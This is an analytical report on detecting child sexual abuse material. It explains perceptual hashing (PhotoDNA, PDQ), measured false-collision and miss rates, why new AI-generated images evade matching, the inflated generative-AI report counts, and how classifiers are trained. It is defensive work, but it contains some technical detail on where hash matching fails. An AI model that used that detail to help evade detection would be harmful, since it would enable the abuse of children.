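# Why matching against known images fails for new synthetic content, and what should replace it

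## Background: who looks for abusive images and how detection errors are counted

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or videos that show the sexual abuse or sexualisation of a child. Online services find it mainly through known-item matching, which compares each upload with a list of fingerprints taken from images that people have reviewed and verified as illegal. An image that nobody has verified has no fingerprint on any list, so matching misses it. People have always produced such images with cameras, and now also produce them with AI image generators. To find them, a service needs a classifier, a trained model that scores how likely a file is to belong to a category. The score is an estimate, so it matters how often it is wrong and in which direction.

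Four parties handle the files. Platforms are the companies that run the services where the files turn up. In the United States, they report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that has run a national reporting system, the CyberTipline, since 1998. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK nonprofit, assesses material from the web and from police, gets it taken down, and supplies fingerprints to companies. Police forces investigate.

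The same matching method applies to other kinds of content. In *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), the British regulator Ofcom recommends it for intimate images shared without consent. New UK rules extend it to terrorist material, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026). CSAM is the best case to study because it has the most developed systems, data and law of the three.

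### The path of one file

When someone uploads an image to an American photo-sharing service, the service's software may compute the image's fingerprint, called a hash, and look for it on a hash list, a shared database of fingerprints of verified abusive material. If the hash matches, the software flags the file. If it doesn't, and the service also runs a classifier, the classifier scores the image and flags it when the score passes a threshold the company has chosen. Many services stop at the hash check, and some don't check at all.

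US law lets a platform choose whether to look for CSAM. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), a company with "actual knowledge" of apparent CSAM must report it as soon as reasonably possible, but the section doesn't require the company to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for it. The UK has gone further. Ofcom's codes of practice under the Online Safety Act call for hash matching, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*.

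Human review belongs at the next step, where a moderator may open the flagged file and decide whether it is CSAM. But *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* found that platforms sometimes send a report automatically after a hash match, either because they have too few reviewers or because they want to spare staff from seeing the file. The 2024 Stanford Internet Observatory study is based on interviews with 66 people in industry, law enforcement and civil society. The CyberTipline's form has a box marked "File Viewed by Company", which affects what NCMEC and the police may open without a warrant, but platforms often don't indicate whether anyone has viewed the file.

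The platform then files its report, and federal law lets it decide most of what to include. The report may contain the user's email and IP address, the time of the upload, the image itself and the conversation around it, or very little. The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) extended the time a platform must keep the reported material from 90 days to a year. It also raised the maximum fine for a first knowing and wilful failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for the largest platforms.

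The CyberTipline received 21.3 million of these reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Those from companies included 61.8 million images, videos and other files. Members of the public sent only about 170,000 reports. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but just over 300 did so that year. Five of them accounted for over three quarters of the total, so any national statistic about reported CSAM largely reflects those five companies' practices.

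NCMEC first works out which files are new, because the same images are submitted repeatedly. Images of one child have circulated for 20 years and have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times. Of the 29.4 million images that companies sent in 2025, 13.9 million were unique. NCMEC's analysts label files by type of content and the child's apparent age. Software then recognises labelled files when they are submitted again, so staff can spend their time on unfamiliar material.

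NCMEC also tries to work out where the offence happened and sorts the reports into two groups. A *referral* contains enough for police to act on, usually user details, imagery and a possible location. An *informational* report lacks those things, or concerns a viral image that many people have already reported. The image in an informational report may still be genuine CSAM, so the label doesn't mean a false alarm. NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports for 2025. Together these exceed the number of reports it received that year, so they can't be used as shares of that total.

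Finally, the report reaches the police, usually outside the US. In 2025, 77% of reports involved uploads by users in other countries, and NCMEC passes reports to law enforcement in 170 countries and territories. Domestic reports go to the Internet Crimes Against Children Task Forces and to other local, state and federal agencies. The police decide whether to investigate, often with little information. The Stanford Internet Observatory describes an officer with two reports, each about one person uploading one file. One leads nowhere, while investigating the other uncovers a child whom the uploader is currently abusing, but the officer could not have known from the reports which to open first.

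Once NCMEC's analysts have reviewed an image or video at least three times and confirmed that it is CSAM, they can add its hash to the list that NCMEC shares with platforms, so that platforms can detect copies of it. By the end of 2025, the list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies were using it.

The IWF also supplies hashes, but it finds images through public reports and its own web searches instead of relaying American platforms' reports to the police. It has 17 analysts who do this work and a separate team of 14 assessors who grade the imagery, as IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* explains. Some of the imagery comes from the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), where British police forces store what they collect in investigations. A person looks at every image before its hash goes on the IWF's list, so the list grows only as fast as people can review images, although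 software can compare uploads with it very quickly. In 2025 the IWF added 317,101 hashes this way, for a total of 3,224,085, and 54 of its member organisations subscribed to the list.

### Known, novel and synthetic material

*Known* material is on a hash list, and *novel* material is not on any. *Synthetic* material was generated or altered by an AI system. Novel material may or may not be synthetic, and a synthetic file becomes known once someone adds it to a hash list.

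A new photograph of abuse is novel but not synthetic, while an AI-generated image is both when it is first uploaded. If an IWF assessor grades the AI-generated image as criminal, its hash goes on a list. The image is then synthetic but known, and any subscribing platform can catch exact copies of it by ordinary matching. British law treats AI images that are indistinguishable from photographs as photographs, and such images already go on the main hash list, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. NCMEC offers platforms a list specifically for AI-generated CSAM, which OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends to software developers. Platforms can also keep their own hashes. Google's *Transparency Report* describes how the company may hash newly identified CSAM and add it to an internal repository.

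Whether an image is "known" also depends on the service, which can match only against the lists it holds. Of the roughly 2,000 companies registered with the CyberTipline, 78 use NCMEC's list. Some of the others may get hashes elsewhere, but for a company with no list, every image is effectively new.

Google estimates that about 90% of the imagery it reports to the CyberTipline is already known, according to NCMEC's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms*. This is one company's estimate, and NCMEC adds that platforms don't typically disclose which tool caught which file. More importantly, the estimate covers only the imagery Google found. If matching finds known images more reliably than classifiers find novel ones, as seems likely, then novel images make up more than a tenth of the abusive imagery actually present, but the estimate doesn't show how much more.

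Counts of synthetic material have a similar weakness. The IWF recorded 449,298 images of child sexual abuse in 2025 and found 4,586 of them, about 1%, to be AI-generated. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports that NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025, while the companies that submitted files marked only about 11,000. The reporting form has had a box for this since October 2023. So the platforms, which see files first, mostly don't record which ones are synthetic, and the specialists who do record it have to judge by eye. That is getting harder, because IWF analysts used to point to an overly polished look, but in 2025 they also saw AI images that were grainy, badly lit and ordinary. Some synthetic images have presumably been counted as photographs.

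A much larger figure, about 1.5 million, is the total number of reports NCMEC received in 2025 with some connection to generative AI. Of these, 1.1 million came from Amazon AI Services and contained no actionable information, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). They concerned suspected CSAM in datasets for training AI, not material generated by AI. Just over 7,000 reports involved users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM. About 30,000 more involved attempts to generate it from uploaded images and text prompts, and about 145,000 involved the use of AI tools on existing CSAM files.

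### Counting errors

A system that checks a file for CSAM can produce one of four outcomes. A *true positive* is a CSAM file that the system flags, and a *false positive* is an innocent file that it flags. A *false negative* is a CSAM file that it does not flag, and a *true negative* is an innocent file that it does not flag.

Take an imaginary service that checks 1,000 files, of which 10 are CSAM. (One in a hundred keeps the arithmetic easy. It isn't a measured rate.)

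| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM | 9 true positives | 1 false negative | 10 |
| Innocent | 9 false positives | 981 true negatives | 990 |
| Total | 18 | 982 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- **Prevalence** is the share of all files examined that really are CSAM: 10 out of 1,000, or 1%.
- **Recall** is the share of the CSAM that the system flags: 9 out of 10, or 90%.
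- **False-positive rate** is the share of innocent files that the system flags: 9 out of 990, or about 0.9%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged files that really are CSAM: 9 out of 18, or 50%.

People often mix up the last two. The company that sells this system can truthfully advertise a false-positive rate below 1%, while the moderator who opens the flagged files will find that half of them are innocent. Both figures come from the same nine mistakes, but the company divides them by all the innocent files, and the moderator divides them by the much smaller number of flagged files.

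If the same system scans 1,000 files of which 500 are CSAM, perhaps from a seized hard drive, it still catches 90% of the CSAM, or 450 files, and still flags 0.9% of the innocent files, or four or five. Precision is now about 99%, and only the prevalence has changed. You therefore can't infer much about precision in one setting from precision in another unless you know how common the target is in each (Bayes' rule gives the exact relation). The false-positive rate carries over better, provided the innocent files in the two settings are similar.

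Precision is also the easiest of these to measure, because reviewers can check the flagged files. Recall is much harder, because the missed files are among the unflagged ones that nobody reviewed. A company has to estimate recall on a test collection where it already knows which files are abusive, or pay people to search samples of unflagged files.

Human reports have a precision too. The IWF assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed that 311,610 of them (69%) contained or led to CSAM, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The total combines tips from the public with the analysts' own searches, so it doesn't give the accuracy of either, but it is some indication of how often reports are confirmed even when people make them.

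All of these measures require someone to classify each file correctly, which is sometimes difficult. In 2025 the IWF assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from CAID, the police database, and judged a significant proportion of them not to be criminal. Many fell short of the threshold in UK law. In others, the assessors could not be completely sure that the person shown was a child. In October 2025 the IWF began sorting some of these images into a new "exploitative" category, which includes lawful pictures of children who are shown being abused in other images. It placed more than 72,000 images there in a little over two months. If a classifier flags one of them, the flag is legally a false positive, but it might still be very useful to an investigator.

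An error rate also depends on where along the file's path it is measured. If a moderator checks the 18 flagged files in the table, discards the nine innocent ones and reports the rest to NCMEC, the precision of the flags is 50% and the precision of the reports is 100%. If the platform reports every flag automatically, both figures are 50%, and the nine innocent users enter a police referral system.

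## How matching against known images works and why new images escape it

The copy of an image that someone uploads is rarely the same file that reviewers verified, because apps shrink and recompress pictures, which changes the file's bytes. A cryptographic hash, which software uses to check that a download arrived intact, works poorly here because changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. Services mostly use a perceptual hash instead, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same as long as the picture looks nearly the same. The software then has to measure how far apart two fingerprints are, and someone has to decide what distance still counts as a match.

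Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed the best-known perceptual hash, PhotoDNA, in 2009. NCMEC and hundreds of companies use it, according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel's *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper. Microsoft has never published the exact algorithm, but Facebook (now Meta) released its own hash, PDQ, as open-source code in 2019, so PDQ is easier to follow step by step.

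### From a picture to a fingerprint

PDQ first converts the image to greyscale and shrinks it to a grid of 64 by 64 points. After this step, called normalisation, a large photo and the small copy that a messaging app made of it look almost identical.

PDQ then extracts features using the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the 4,096 brightness values as a sum of wave patterns. These range from very broad (the left half is lighter than the right) to very fine (the texture of grass). PDQ keeps 256 of the broad patterns and discards the rest. Resizing and compression mostly damage fine detail, so the broad patterns change little.

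PDQ finds the median strength of those 256 patterns, then writes a 1 for each pattern above the median and a 0 for each of the others. These 256 bits are the image's hash.

Comparing two hashes means counting the positions where they differ, a number called the Hamming distance. The short strings 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and eighth positions, so their distance is 2. Two PDQ hashes can be anywhere from 0 to 256 apart, and unrelated pictures tend to be around 128 apart, much as two strings of coin flips would be. The last step applies the threshold, commonly 31 for PDQ, so two pictures match if at most 31 of the 256 bits differ. If the bits were coin flips, two unrelated pictures would come that close about once in 10^37 comparisons. Real pictures have far more in common than coin flips do, so the true rate is higher, and measuring it requires testing real pictures.

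PhotoDNA works the same way with different arithmetic. In outline, it turns the picture grey, scales it to a fixed size, divides it into a grid and measures how the brightness changes within each cell. The output is 144 numbers between 0 and 255, or 1,152 bits. Researchers usually compare two of these hashes by their L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. Microsoft hasn't disclosed which distance or threshold it uses, but earlier research recommended an L2 threshold between 150 and 175. A distance of 150, spread evenly over the 144 numbers, is a difference of only 12.5 in each.

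A third hash, Apple's NeuralHash, reduces a picture to 96 bits using features learned by a neural network rather than designed by engineers. In 2021, Apple proposed running it on people's own devices to check photos bound for iCloud storage against a list of known CSAM. Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security, but the code is still on its devices.

All three hashes fit the same rule. Write H(x) for the hash of an upload x, d for the distance between two hashes, and τ for the threshold. The system flags x if the list contains some image y for which

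d(H(x), H(y)) ≤ τ

That rule doesn't refer to children or abuse. People decided y was illegal when they verified it for the list, and the software applies their decision to x only because x looks like y.

### How often the match is wrong

In 2023 the European Commission reported to the EU's Parliament and Council that PhotoDNA's false-positive rate was "no more than 1 in 50 billion, based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced that figure to a 2019 report by Farid, who gave no method for it. The figure was a design target before anyone cited it as a result. In 2008, before PhotoDNA existed, Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up requirements that such a tool should misclassify an image at most once in 50 billion and correctly classify at least 99% of abusive images. Someone may have tested the false-positive rate properly before it was cited, but no independent evaluation seems to have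 confirmed it.

The two researchers ran their own test on CelebA, a standard research collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces. They used leaked code to compute a PhotoDNA hash for each picture and compared all of the roughly 20 billion pairs. They then checked by eye whether the matching pictures looked alike. They also identified at least 4,629 pictures that duplicated or closely resembled another in the collection, and counted how many of these PhotoDNA failed to match. According to the paper, the results hold for the version of PhotoDNA now in use.

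| | L2 threshold 150 | L2 threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|
| False collisions (pairs of different-looking pictures that match) | 1 | 32 |
| Near-duplicates missed | 24.1% | 17.8% |
| Estimated share of pictures with a false collision, in a set of 10 million | 0.05% | 1.6% |
| The same, in a set of 100 million | 0.51% | 16.1% |

Earlier research found no false collisions below a distance of 200 and reported detection rates above 99% for thresholds in this range. Here, the first false collision occurred at a distance of 144.

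These hashes distinguish faces poorly because portraits resemble each other. The problem is clearest with NeuralHash. If its 96 bits were independent coin flips, you would expect to hash about 2^48 pictures (280 trillion) before two of them shared a hash by accident. With the faces in CelebA, it took about 70,000. On a second collection, of pictures without people, each NeuralHash bit was 1 roughly half the time, and neither NeuralHash nor PhotoDNA produced any false collisions. On faces, 30 of the 96 bits were heavily skewed towards 0 or 1, and many of them were correlated, so the hashes were concentrated in a small part of the available space. Apple reproduced all of the NeuralHash results.

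The last two rows of the table are extrapolations from this crowding. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that a perfectly random hash would collide as often as PhotoDNA did if it were only about 34 bits long at the stricter threshold, or 29 at the looser one. PhotoDNA's hashes are nominally 1,152 bits long. They then calculated how often random hashes of those shorter lengths would collide in larger sets.

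They conclude that PhotoDNA falls short of 1 in 50 billion by many orders of magnitude. Whether that's fair depends on whether the 50 billion counts comparisons or images. One false collision in about 20 billion comparisons is fairly close to the claim, although a single event is weak evidence for any rate. But the 2008 requirement was about misclassifying an image, and a service compares each image with its whole list. Against the 12.1 million hashes on NCMEC's list, the same error rate would mean that about one innocent portrait in 1,600 matches something. At the looser threshold, it would be about one in 50. The European Commission didn't specify whether its figure was per comparison or per image.

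Even so, one in 1,600 is probably much too pessimistic for a real service. The experiment compared every portrait in one set with every other, whereas a service compares mixed uploads (pets, receipts, landscapes, some faces) with a list of abuse images. The experiment didn't measure how often those collide, and it included no CSAM. The researchers asked organisations that hold such material to help with a test, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper. They accept that error rates on real CSAM may be somewhat lower, and that CelebA is a narrow collection, mostly frontal shots and more than 70% white faces. The 16.1% figure also assumes a list of 100 million hashes, about eight times the length of NCMEC's.

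The miss rates of 18% to 24% presumably also overstate how often PhotoDNA misses true copies. The near-duplicates included identical pictures and pictures with a different filter, but also pairs in which the same person held a very similar pose. Those pairs may be separate photographs, and it's debatable whether a tool for finding copies should match them. Still, PhotoDNA's miss rate for true copies would have to be far below 18% to meet the 99% requirement.

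Meta reported a false-positive rate of 0.12% after appeals for 2024, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel consider in line with their estimates. The agreement may be a coincidence, because Meta's rate is most likely the share of flagged items that it later restored, whereas the estimates in the table are shares of all the pictures in a set.

These doubts do not affect the comparison between the two thresholds, because both were tested on the same pictures. Raising the threshold from 150 to 175 found about 300 more near-duplicates but produced 32 times as many false collisions.

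### Why a new image has nothing to match

An upload can satisfy the matching rule in two ways. It may be a copy or light edit of a listed image, in which case the hash is designed to produce a small distance. Or it may be unrelated to any listed image and have a hash that happens to be close to a listed one. A newly generated image, like a new photograph, is not derived from any listed image, so it can match only by accident.

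(Near-twins are a partial exception. Two photographs from the same second may have hashes that lie close together, and so may two almost identical outputs of one generator. If one twin is on the list, matching may catch the other. But somebody still had to find the first one.)

Innocent pictures match the list by accident about as often as new abusive images do. On the pessimistic CelebA figures, with a list as long as NCMEC's, matching at the stricter threshold would flag about one in 1,600 new abusive images and about one in 1,600 innocent portraits. At the looser threshold, it would flag one in 50 of each. In the terms of the earlier error table, recall on new images roughly equals the false-positive rate, so a flag carries no information about whether a new image is abusive. Loosening the threshold until the system flagged half of all new abusive images would also make it flag about half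 of all innocent portraits.

The hash encodes how a picture looks, not what it shows. A photo of a brown dog lying on a lawn and a photo of a different dog running along a beach have quite different arrangements of light and dark, so their hashes will be far apart. A photo of a brown cushion on the same lawn could easily be closer to the first photo. No distance threshold includes all the dogs and excludes the cushions, because the hash doesn't measure whether a picture contains a dog.

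Hashes do retain some trace of a picture's content. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite earlier work in which researchers guessed a picture's category from its NeuralHash, with a success rate of up to 52% in some categories. New abusive images may also resemble listed ones in composition a little more than holiday photos do. But using that trace would mean training a model to recognise categories, and that model would be a classifier working from a 96-bit hash when it could use the whole picture.

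According to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), its analysts can often recognise an AI-generated image of a real victim as synthetic only because they know the child and know that the scene never took place. Hash matching compares only appearance, so it misses such an image even if older images of the child have been on hash lists for years. The new picture has a new composition and therefore a new hash.

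### How much a growing list can catch

Once a new image's hash is added to a list, matching can catch later copies of it. This helps more when people share the same image often.

Suppose that people share each new image k times in total, and that its hash reaches the list only after the first m of those. The first m copies get through. At best, matching catches all the others, so the share it catches is at most

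(k − m) / k

if k is larger than m, and zero if it isn't.

| Times people share the image (k) | Most that matching can catch if m = 1 | Most that matching can catch if m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 90% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

Matching against known images works very well for images that circulate for years, and delays in updating the list do little harm. It can't catch an image that someone makes, sends once and never uses again. Even if reviewers added the hash within a second of the upload, no second copy would arrive to match it.

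The real share will be lower than the table shows, because a list only helps the services that hold it and the hash misses some copies. If the hash recognises 80% of copies, the 90% in the table becomes 72%. And m includes every copy that circulated before anyone noticed the image. Matching can't make that first discovery, which has to come from a user's report, a police seizure, an analyst's search or a classifier.

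Generators make this worse by adding images that people share only once or twice. Suppose people upload each of 100 images 100 times to a service, with m = 1. Matching can catch at most 9,900 of those 10,000 uploads, or 99%. If people then upload 10,000 generated images once each, matching can still catch at most 9,900, which is now 49.5% of the 20,000 uploads. The hash, the list and the threshold are as good as before. The service wouldn't see the change in its own statistics, because it would still count 9,900 matches and have no record of what it missed.

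NCMEC's figures give a rough idea of k. Just under half of the images that companies sent in 2025 were unique, so each appeared about twice on average. Companies also sent 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique, so each appeared between three and four times on average. If the list had been empty in January and every file had been added when it first appeared, matching could have caught about 53% of the images and 72% of the videos. These percentages only illustrate the formula, because many of the files had already been on lists for years, and companies find much of what they report by matching, which inflates the number of repeats.

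### What matching still catches

Some generated images do recirculate, and services can catch the copies with the IWF's main list or the NCMEC list for AI-generated material. The IWF keeps a separate list for cartoons and other images that nobody would mistake for photographs. In 2025, its analysts assessed 81 AI-generated images of that kind as prohibited.

Matching also catches known images after ordinary resizing and compression, and it may still work when an AI tool has changed a small part of one. If the tool has redrawn most of the picture, the result is effectively new. The original may well be on a list, though, so the company that runs the tool can match it at upload. People can sometimes evade matching by deliberately altering files, so it works best against those who share images without trying to disguise them.

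Sometimes an image can be on the list before a service has ever seen it, so m in the formula can be zero. Through NCMEC's Take It Down programme, people can submit the hash of a sexual image of themselves from before they turned 18, whether the image is real or AI-generated. Participating platforms receive the hashes and can look for copies. In 2025 the programme received more than 130,000 submissions, covering more than 273,000 images and videos. It suits a common kind of case, in which classmates make a fake nude of a child and pass it around a school, because the child often learns of the image early and it is likely to circulate further. Report Remove, a similar British service, had already received more reports from children about faked or manipulated images of themselves by early October 2026 than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of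 2026 already exceed* (2026).

Matching is also very fast. The 2008 requirements allowed two milliseconds per image. A match points to a specific image that people have already examined, so it carries more legal weight than a classifier's score. Matching can't find new material, but that is little reason to give it up.

### How many generated images there are

AI-generated images made up about 1% of the abusive images the IWF recorded in 2025, but their number is rising quickly, which makes the gap in matching more serious. IWF analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as CSAM in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The monthly average rose from about 380 to about 1,050.

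The IWF's publications give two other totals for 2025, 4,586 and 8,029. The first counts only still images, and the second adds 3,443 videos. The difference between 4,586 and 4,512 is harder to explain, but the IWF's figures vary slightly between releases. For example, its January 2026 publication *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* put the number of videos at 3,440.

The combined total matters for reading the trend. It was 14% higher than the total for 2024, according to IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026), and the 2024 total included only 13 videos. That implies roughly 7,000 still images in 2024, so the number of stills must have *fallen* by about a third in 2025 while the number of videos exploded. The 40% rise is therefore a rise from a low year, and it leaves out videos altogether. (Services match videos with separate hashes,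 such as Meta's TMK+PDQF, but a new video has no listed ancestor either.)

The IWF's figures count what a small team of analysts found, mostly where someone had posted it. They will rarely include an image that one person generates and keeps, or sends to one other person, so they are best read as a minimum. Those images have the lowest k, and matching is least useful for them.

The American numbers are far larger and much harder to interpret. Companies can mark a CyberTipline report "Generative AI", and NCMEC received 485,000 reports with that mark in the first half of 2025, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon submitted 380,000 of the 485,000. The *New York Times* ran the 485,000 figure under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet.

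These were the training-data reports mentioned earlier, but the public learned that only in January 2026, from Bloomberg. Amazon had compared its training data with a database of known CSAM, and all 380,000 reports were hash matches from that scan. By Amazon's account, none of them concerned AI-generated material. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed companies and NCMEC about their reporting, wrote to NCMEC the day the Bloomberg story appeared. Her *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that at least 78% of the "Generative AI" reports from those six months involved no AI-generated CSAM. The total had convinced many people that there was a flood of new synthetic images, but most of the reports came from matching against known images.

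The checkbox made this mistake easy. According to NCMEC's technical documentation, ticking it means that a file probably contains AI-generated content. In practice, companies also tick it when they find known CSAM in training data, when a user types a prompt asking for CSAM, or when a user uploads a known image as part of a prompt. A company can explain which of these it means in a free-text field, but it may well not do so when it files hundreds of thousands of automated reports.

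An unknown number of Amazon's reports weren't about CSAM of any kind. A spokesperson said the company used an "over-inclusive threshold" for the scan, "which yields a high percentage of false positives". That's sensible for cleaning a training set, because a false match removes only one innocent picture from a vast collection, while a miss leaves abuse material in the data. Amazon told Engadget for *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* that this was "a deliberately cautious approach" and that it knew of no case in which its models had generated CSAM. Sending every match to a police referral system makes much less sense. The reports contained neither the file nor its hash, so NCMEC couldn't separate the real matches from the false ones. For its consumer photo service, Amazon has human reviewers verify the matches.

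NCMEC had noticed Amazon's unusual volume of reports, which Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called "really an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon and all its subsidiaries had made only 64,195 reports in 2024. But according to Pfefferkorn, NCMEC didn't learn about the false positives until that January.

Excluding Amazon's reports, about 400,000 reports from 2025 had a connection to generative AI, and that isn't a count of new images either. NCMEC groups more than 182,000 of them as cases of people possessing, generating or trying to generate AI-made CSAM, but in the breakdown given earlier, only about 7,000 of those clearly concerned users who had generated or possessed such material. NCMEC says that in more than 133,000 further reports, the companies gave too little information to determine how AI was involved.

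People still use the total to measure growth. In November 2026 the Childlight Global Child Safety Institute published an index in which AI-related reports rose from about 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025, an increase of over 8,400%. The 2025 figure seems to leave out Amazon's reports, which is an improvement. But Walker notes in *Child exploitation reports linked to AI rise more than 8,400%* (2026) that it doesn't represent 400,000 images or victims, and that part of the rise may come from better detection and changes in how companies report.

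NCMEC's staff labelled 158,000 files as AI-generated over three years. That count is a better guide to how much synthetic material reaches the CyberTipline, although it too depends on what companies chose to send and what analysts could recognise. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it has begun rebuilding its reporting system to allow more detailed answers. This will take several years, and companies will still decide how much of the new form to fill in.

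## How classifiers recognise images no one has reported before

A classifier can flag a picture that is far from everything on a hash list, because it detects patterns that many examples share. In the last section's example of a dog on a lawn, a dog on a beach and a cushion on a lawn, a hash might put the cushion closest to the first dog, but a classifier for dogs should give both dogs a high score and the cushion a low one.

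### From a picture to a score

A neural network first converts the picture into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that describes what is in it. The classifier combines those numbers into a score, and the service flags the picture if the score reaches its threshold. *CSAM Detection*, from the moderation company Hive, documents a classifier of this kind that Hive offers with Thorn, a US nonprofit that builds child-safety software. Hive's system creates the embedding, permanently deletes the original file, and then classifies the embedding alone, so Hive doesn't store any CSAM.

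Real embeddings are long, and few of their numbers have a meaning that anyone could name. The arithmetic is easier to follow with three invented ones: how furry a picture looks (f), how grassy (g) and how upholstered (u). Suppose the classifier computes

t = 6f + 0g − 4u − 2

and then squeezes t into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

| Picture | f | g | u | t | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
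| Dog on a lawn | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Dog on a beach | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Cushion on a lawn | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −4.4 | 0.01 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags both dogs but not the cushion, even though neither dog was in its training data.

Training sets the weights (the 6, the 0 and the −4). The software scores thousands of pictures labelled by people, measures how wrong the scores are, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Grass ends up with a weight of zero here because dogs were no more common on lawns than other things were. If every dog in the training pictures had been on a lawn, grass would have earned a positive weight, and the dog on the beach would have scored lower. A classifier generalises to new pictures only as far as its examples allow, and much of what goes wrong with CSAM classifiers comes from similar gaps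 in their training pictures.

Classifiers can recognise new images because engineers train them to give similar scores to different pictures of the same kind. Apple's NeuralHash also starts with a neural network, but engineers trained that network to give copies of one picture the same output.

Some classifiers return more than one score. Hive's returns three, for pornography, CSAM and everything else, which always add up to 1. In Hive's sample response, a file scores 0.98 for CSAM and 0.01 for each of the others. A sexual picture of someone who could be 16 or 20 might instead get 0.50 for CSAM and 0.45 for pornography, and the threshold would then determine whether it is flagged as CSAM. A score of 0.98 doesn't guarantee that 98% of files with that score are CSAM, because that share depends on what people upload. OpenAI also warns developers that it will keep upgrading its general moderation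 model, so rules based on particular scores may need recalibrating.

### Two ways to build one

Training a CSAM classifier requires examples, and possessing them is a crime in most of the world. *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) describes the two designs that developers have settled on.

Developers with lawful access can train classifiers on CSAM that a body such as NCMEC or the IWF has confirmed. Thorn trains its image and video models this way, using material from NCMEC and other partners. Developers without access can combine two models that need no abusive images for training, one that detects nudity and one that estimates age. If the first detects nudity and the second estimates that the person is a child, the system flags the image as possible CSAM.

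The combined system fails when an image lacks the features that either model needs. François and colleagues mention abuse images that don't show the child's face and others without explicit nudity, both of which a directly trained model can learn to recognise. The two models' errors also compound. If the nudity model catches 90% of abusive images and the age estimator correctly identifies a child in 80% of those, the pair catches only 72%. Some innocent pictures also meet both conditions, such as a parent's photo of a toddler in the bath. A photo of a clothed child next to a painting of a nude adult might too, unless the system checks that both findings concern the same person.

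Thorn argues that adult pornography "differs drastically" from CSAM and so makes poor training material. Thorn sells the direct kind of classifier, but its argument is plausible. François and colleagues, who don't sell one, also expect the direct kind to recognise a wider range of abuse.

Training directly on confirmed CSAM can also reproduce the gaps in existing detection tools. Confirmed CSAM includes only what someone has found, and a handful of companies supply most of the reports to NCMEC. If their tools tend to miss a certain kind of image, NCMEC's files will contain few examples of it, and the next classifier trained on those files will probably miss it too. Nudity models and age estimators learn from ordinary legal pictures, so they avoid this particular gap, though they have others.

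Possession law also limits who can test a trained classifier. A university can't legally collect abusive images to measure recall, which is why Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had to test PhotoDNA on images of celebrities. Accuracy figures for CSAM classifiers therefore have to come from the companies that make them or from the few organisations that may lawfully hold the material.

### What OpenAI disclosed about its classifier

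OpenAI has used Thorn's classifier to look for novel CSAM in uploads to its products, according to OpenAI's account of its child-safety work. In November 2026 it released its own classifier, free to organisations it vets. The release included a *model card*, a document that explains how the developers built a model, what it is for and how well it works. Model cards are routine elsewhere in AI, but this is the first for a CSAM classifier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, which makes open-source safety tools, had campaigned for such cards and built the new classifier into its review software.

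OpenAI's model card (2026) covers the classifier's architecture, training data, definitions and deduplication, then tests on stored images and live traffic. The classifier is of the direct kind. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that NCMEC gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases to train and evaluate the model.

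The definitions matter because a classifier learns the distinctions its labellers made. The IWF judged many of the images in the British police database not to be criminal under UK law, so a model trained on the whole database would draw the line differently from the IWF. Rodriguez and colleagues expect classifiers trained on that database to perform differently from OpenAI's.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated images, can change a classifier's measured recall. People often take abuse images in series, with the same child in the same room. If one picture from a series is in the training data and another is in the test set, the classifier can get the test image right by recognising the room. Suppose 30% of the test images come from a series in the training data, and the classifier catches 99% of those but only 75% of new images. Its measured recall would be 82%. Removing exact copies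 wouldn't fix this, and even a perceptual hash would fail to match two photos of one room from different angles. The strictest method is to keep all images of a given child in either the training data or the test set, never both.

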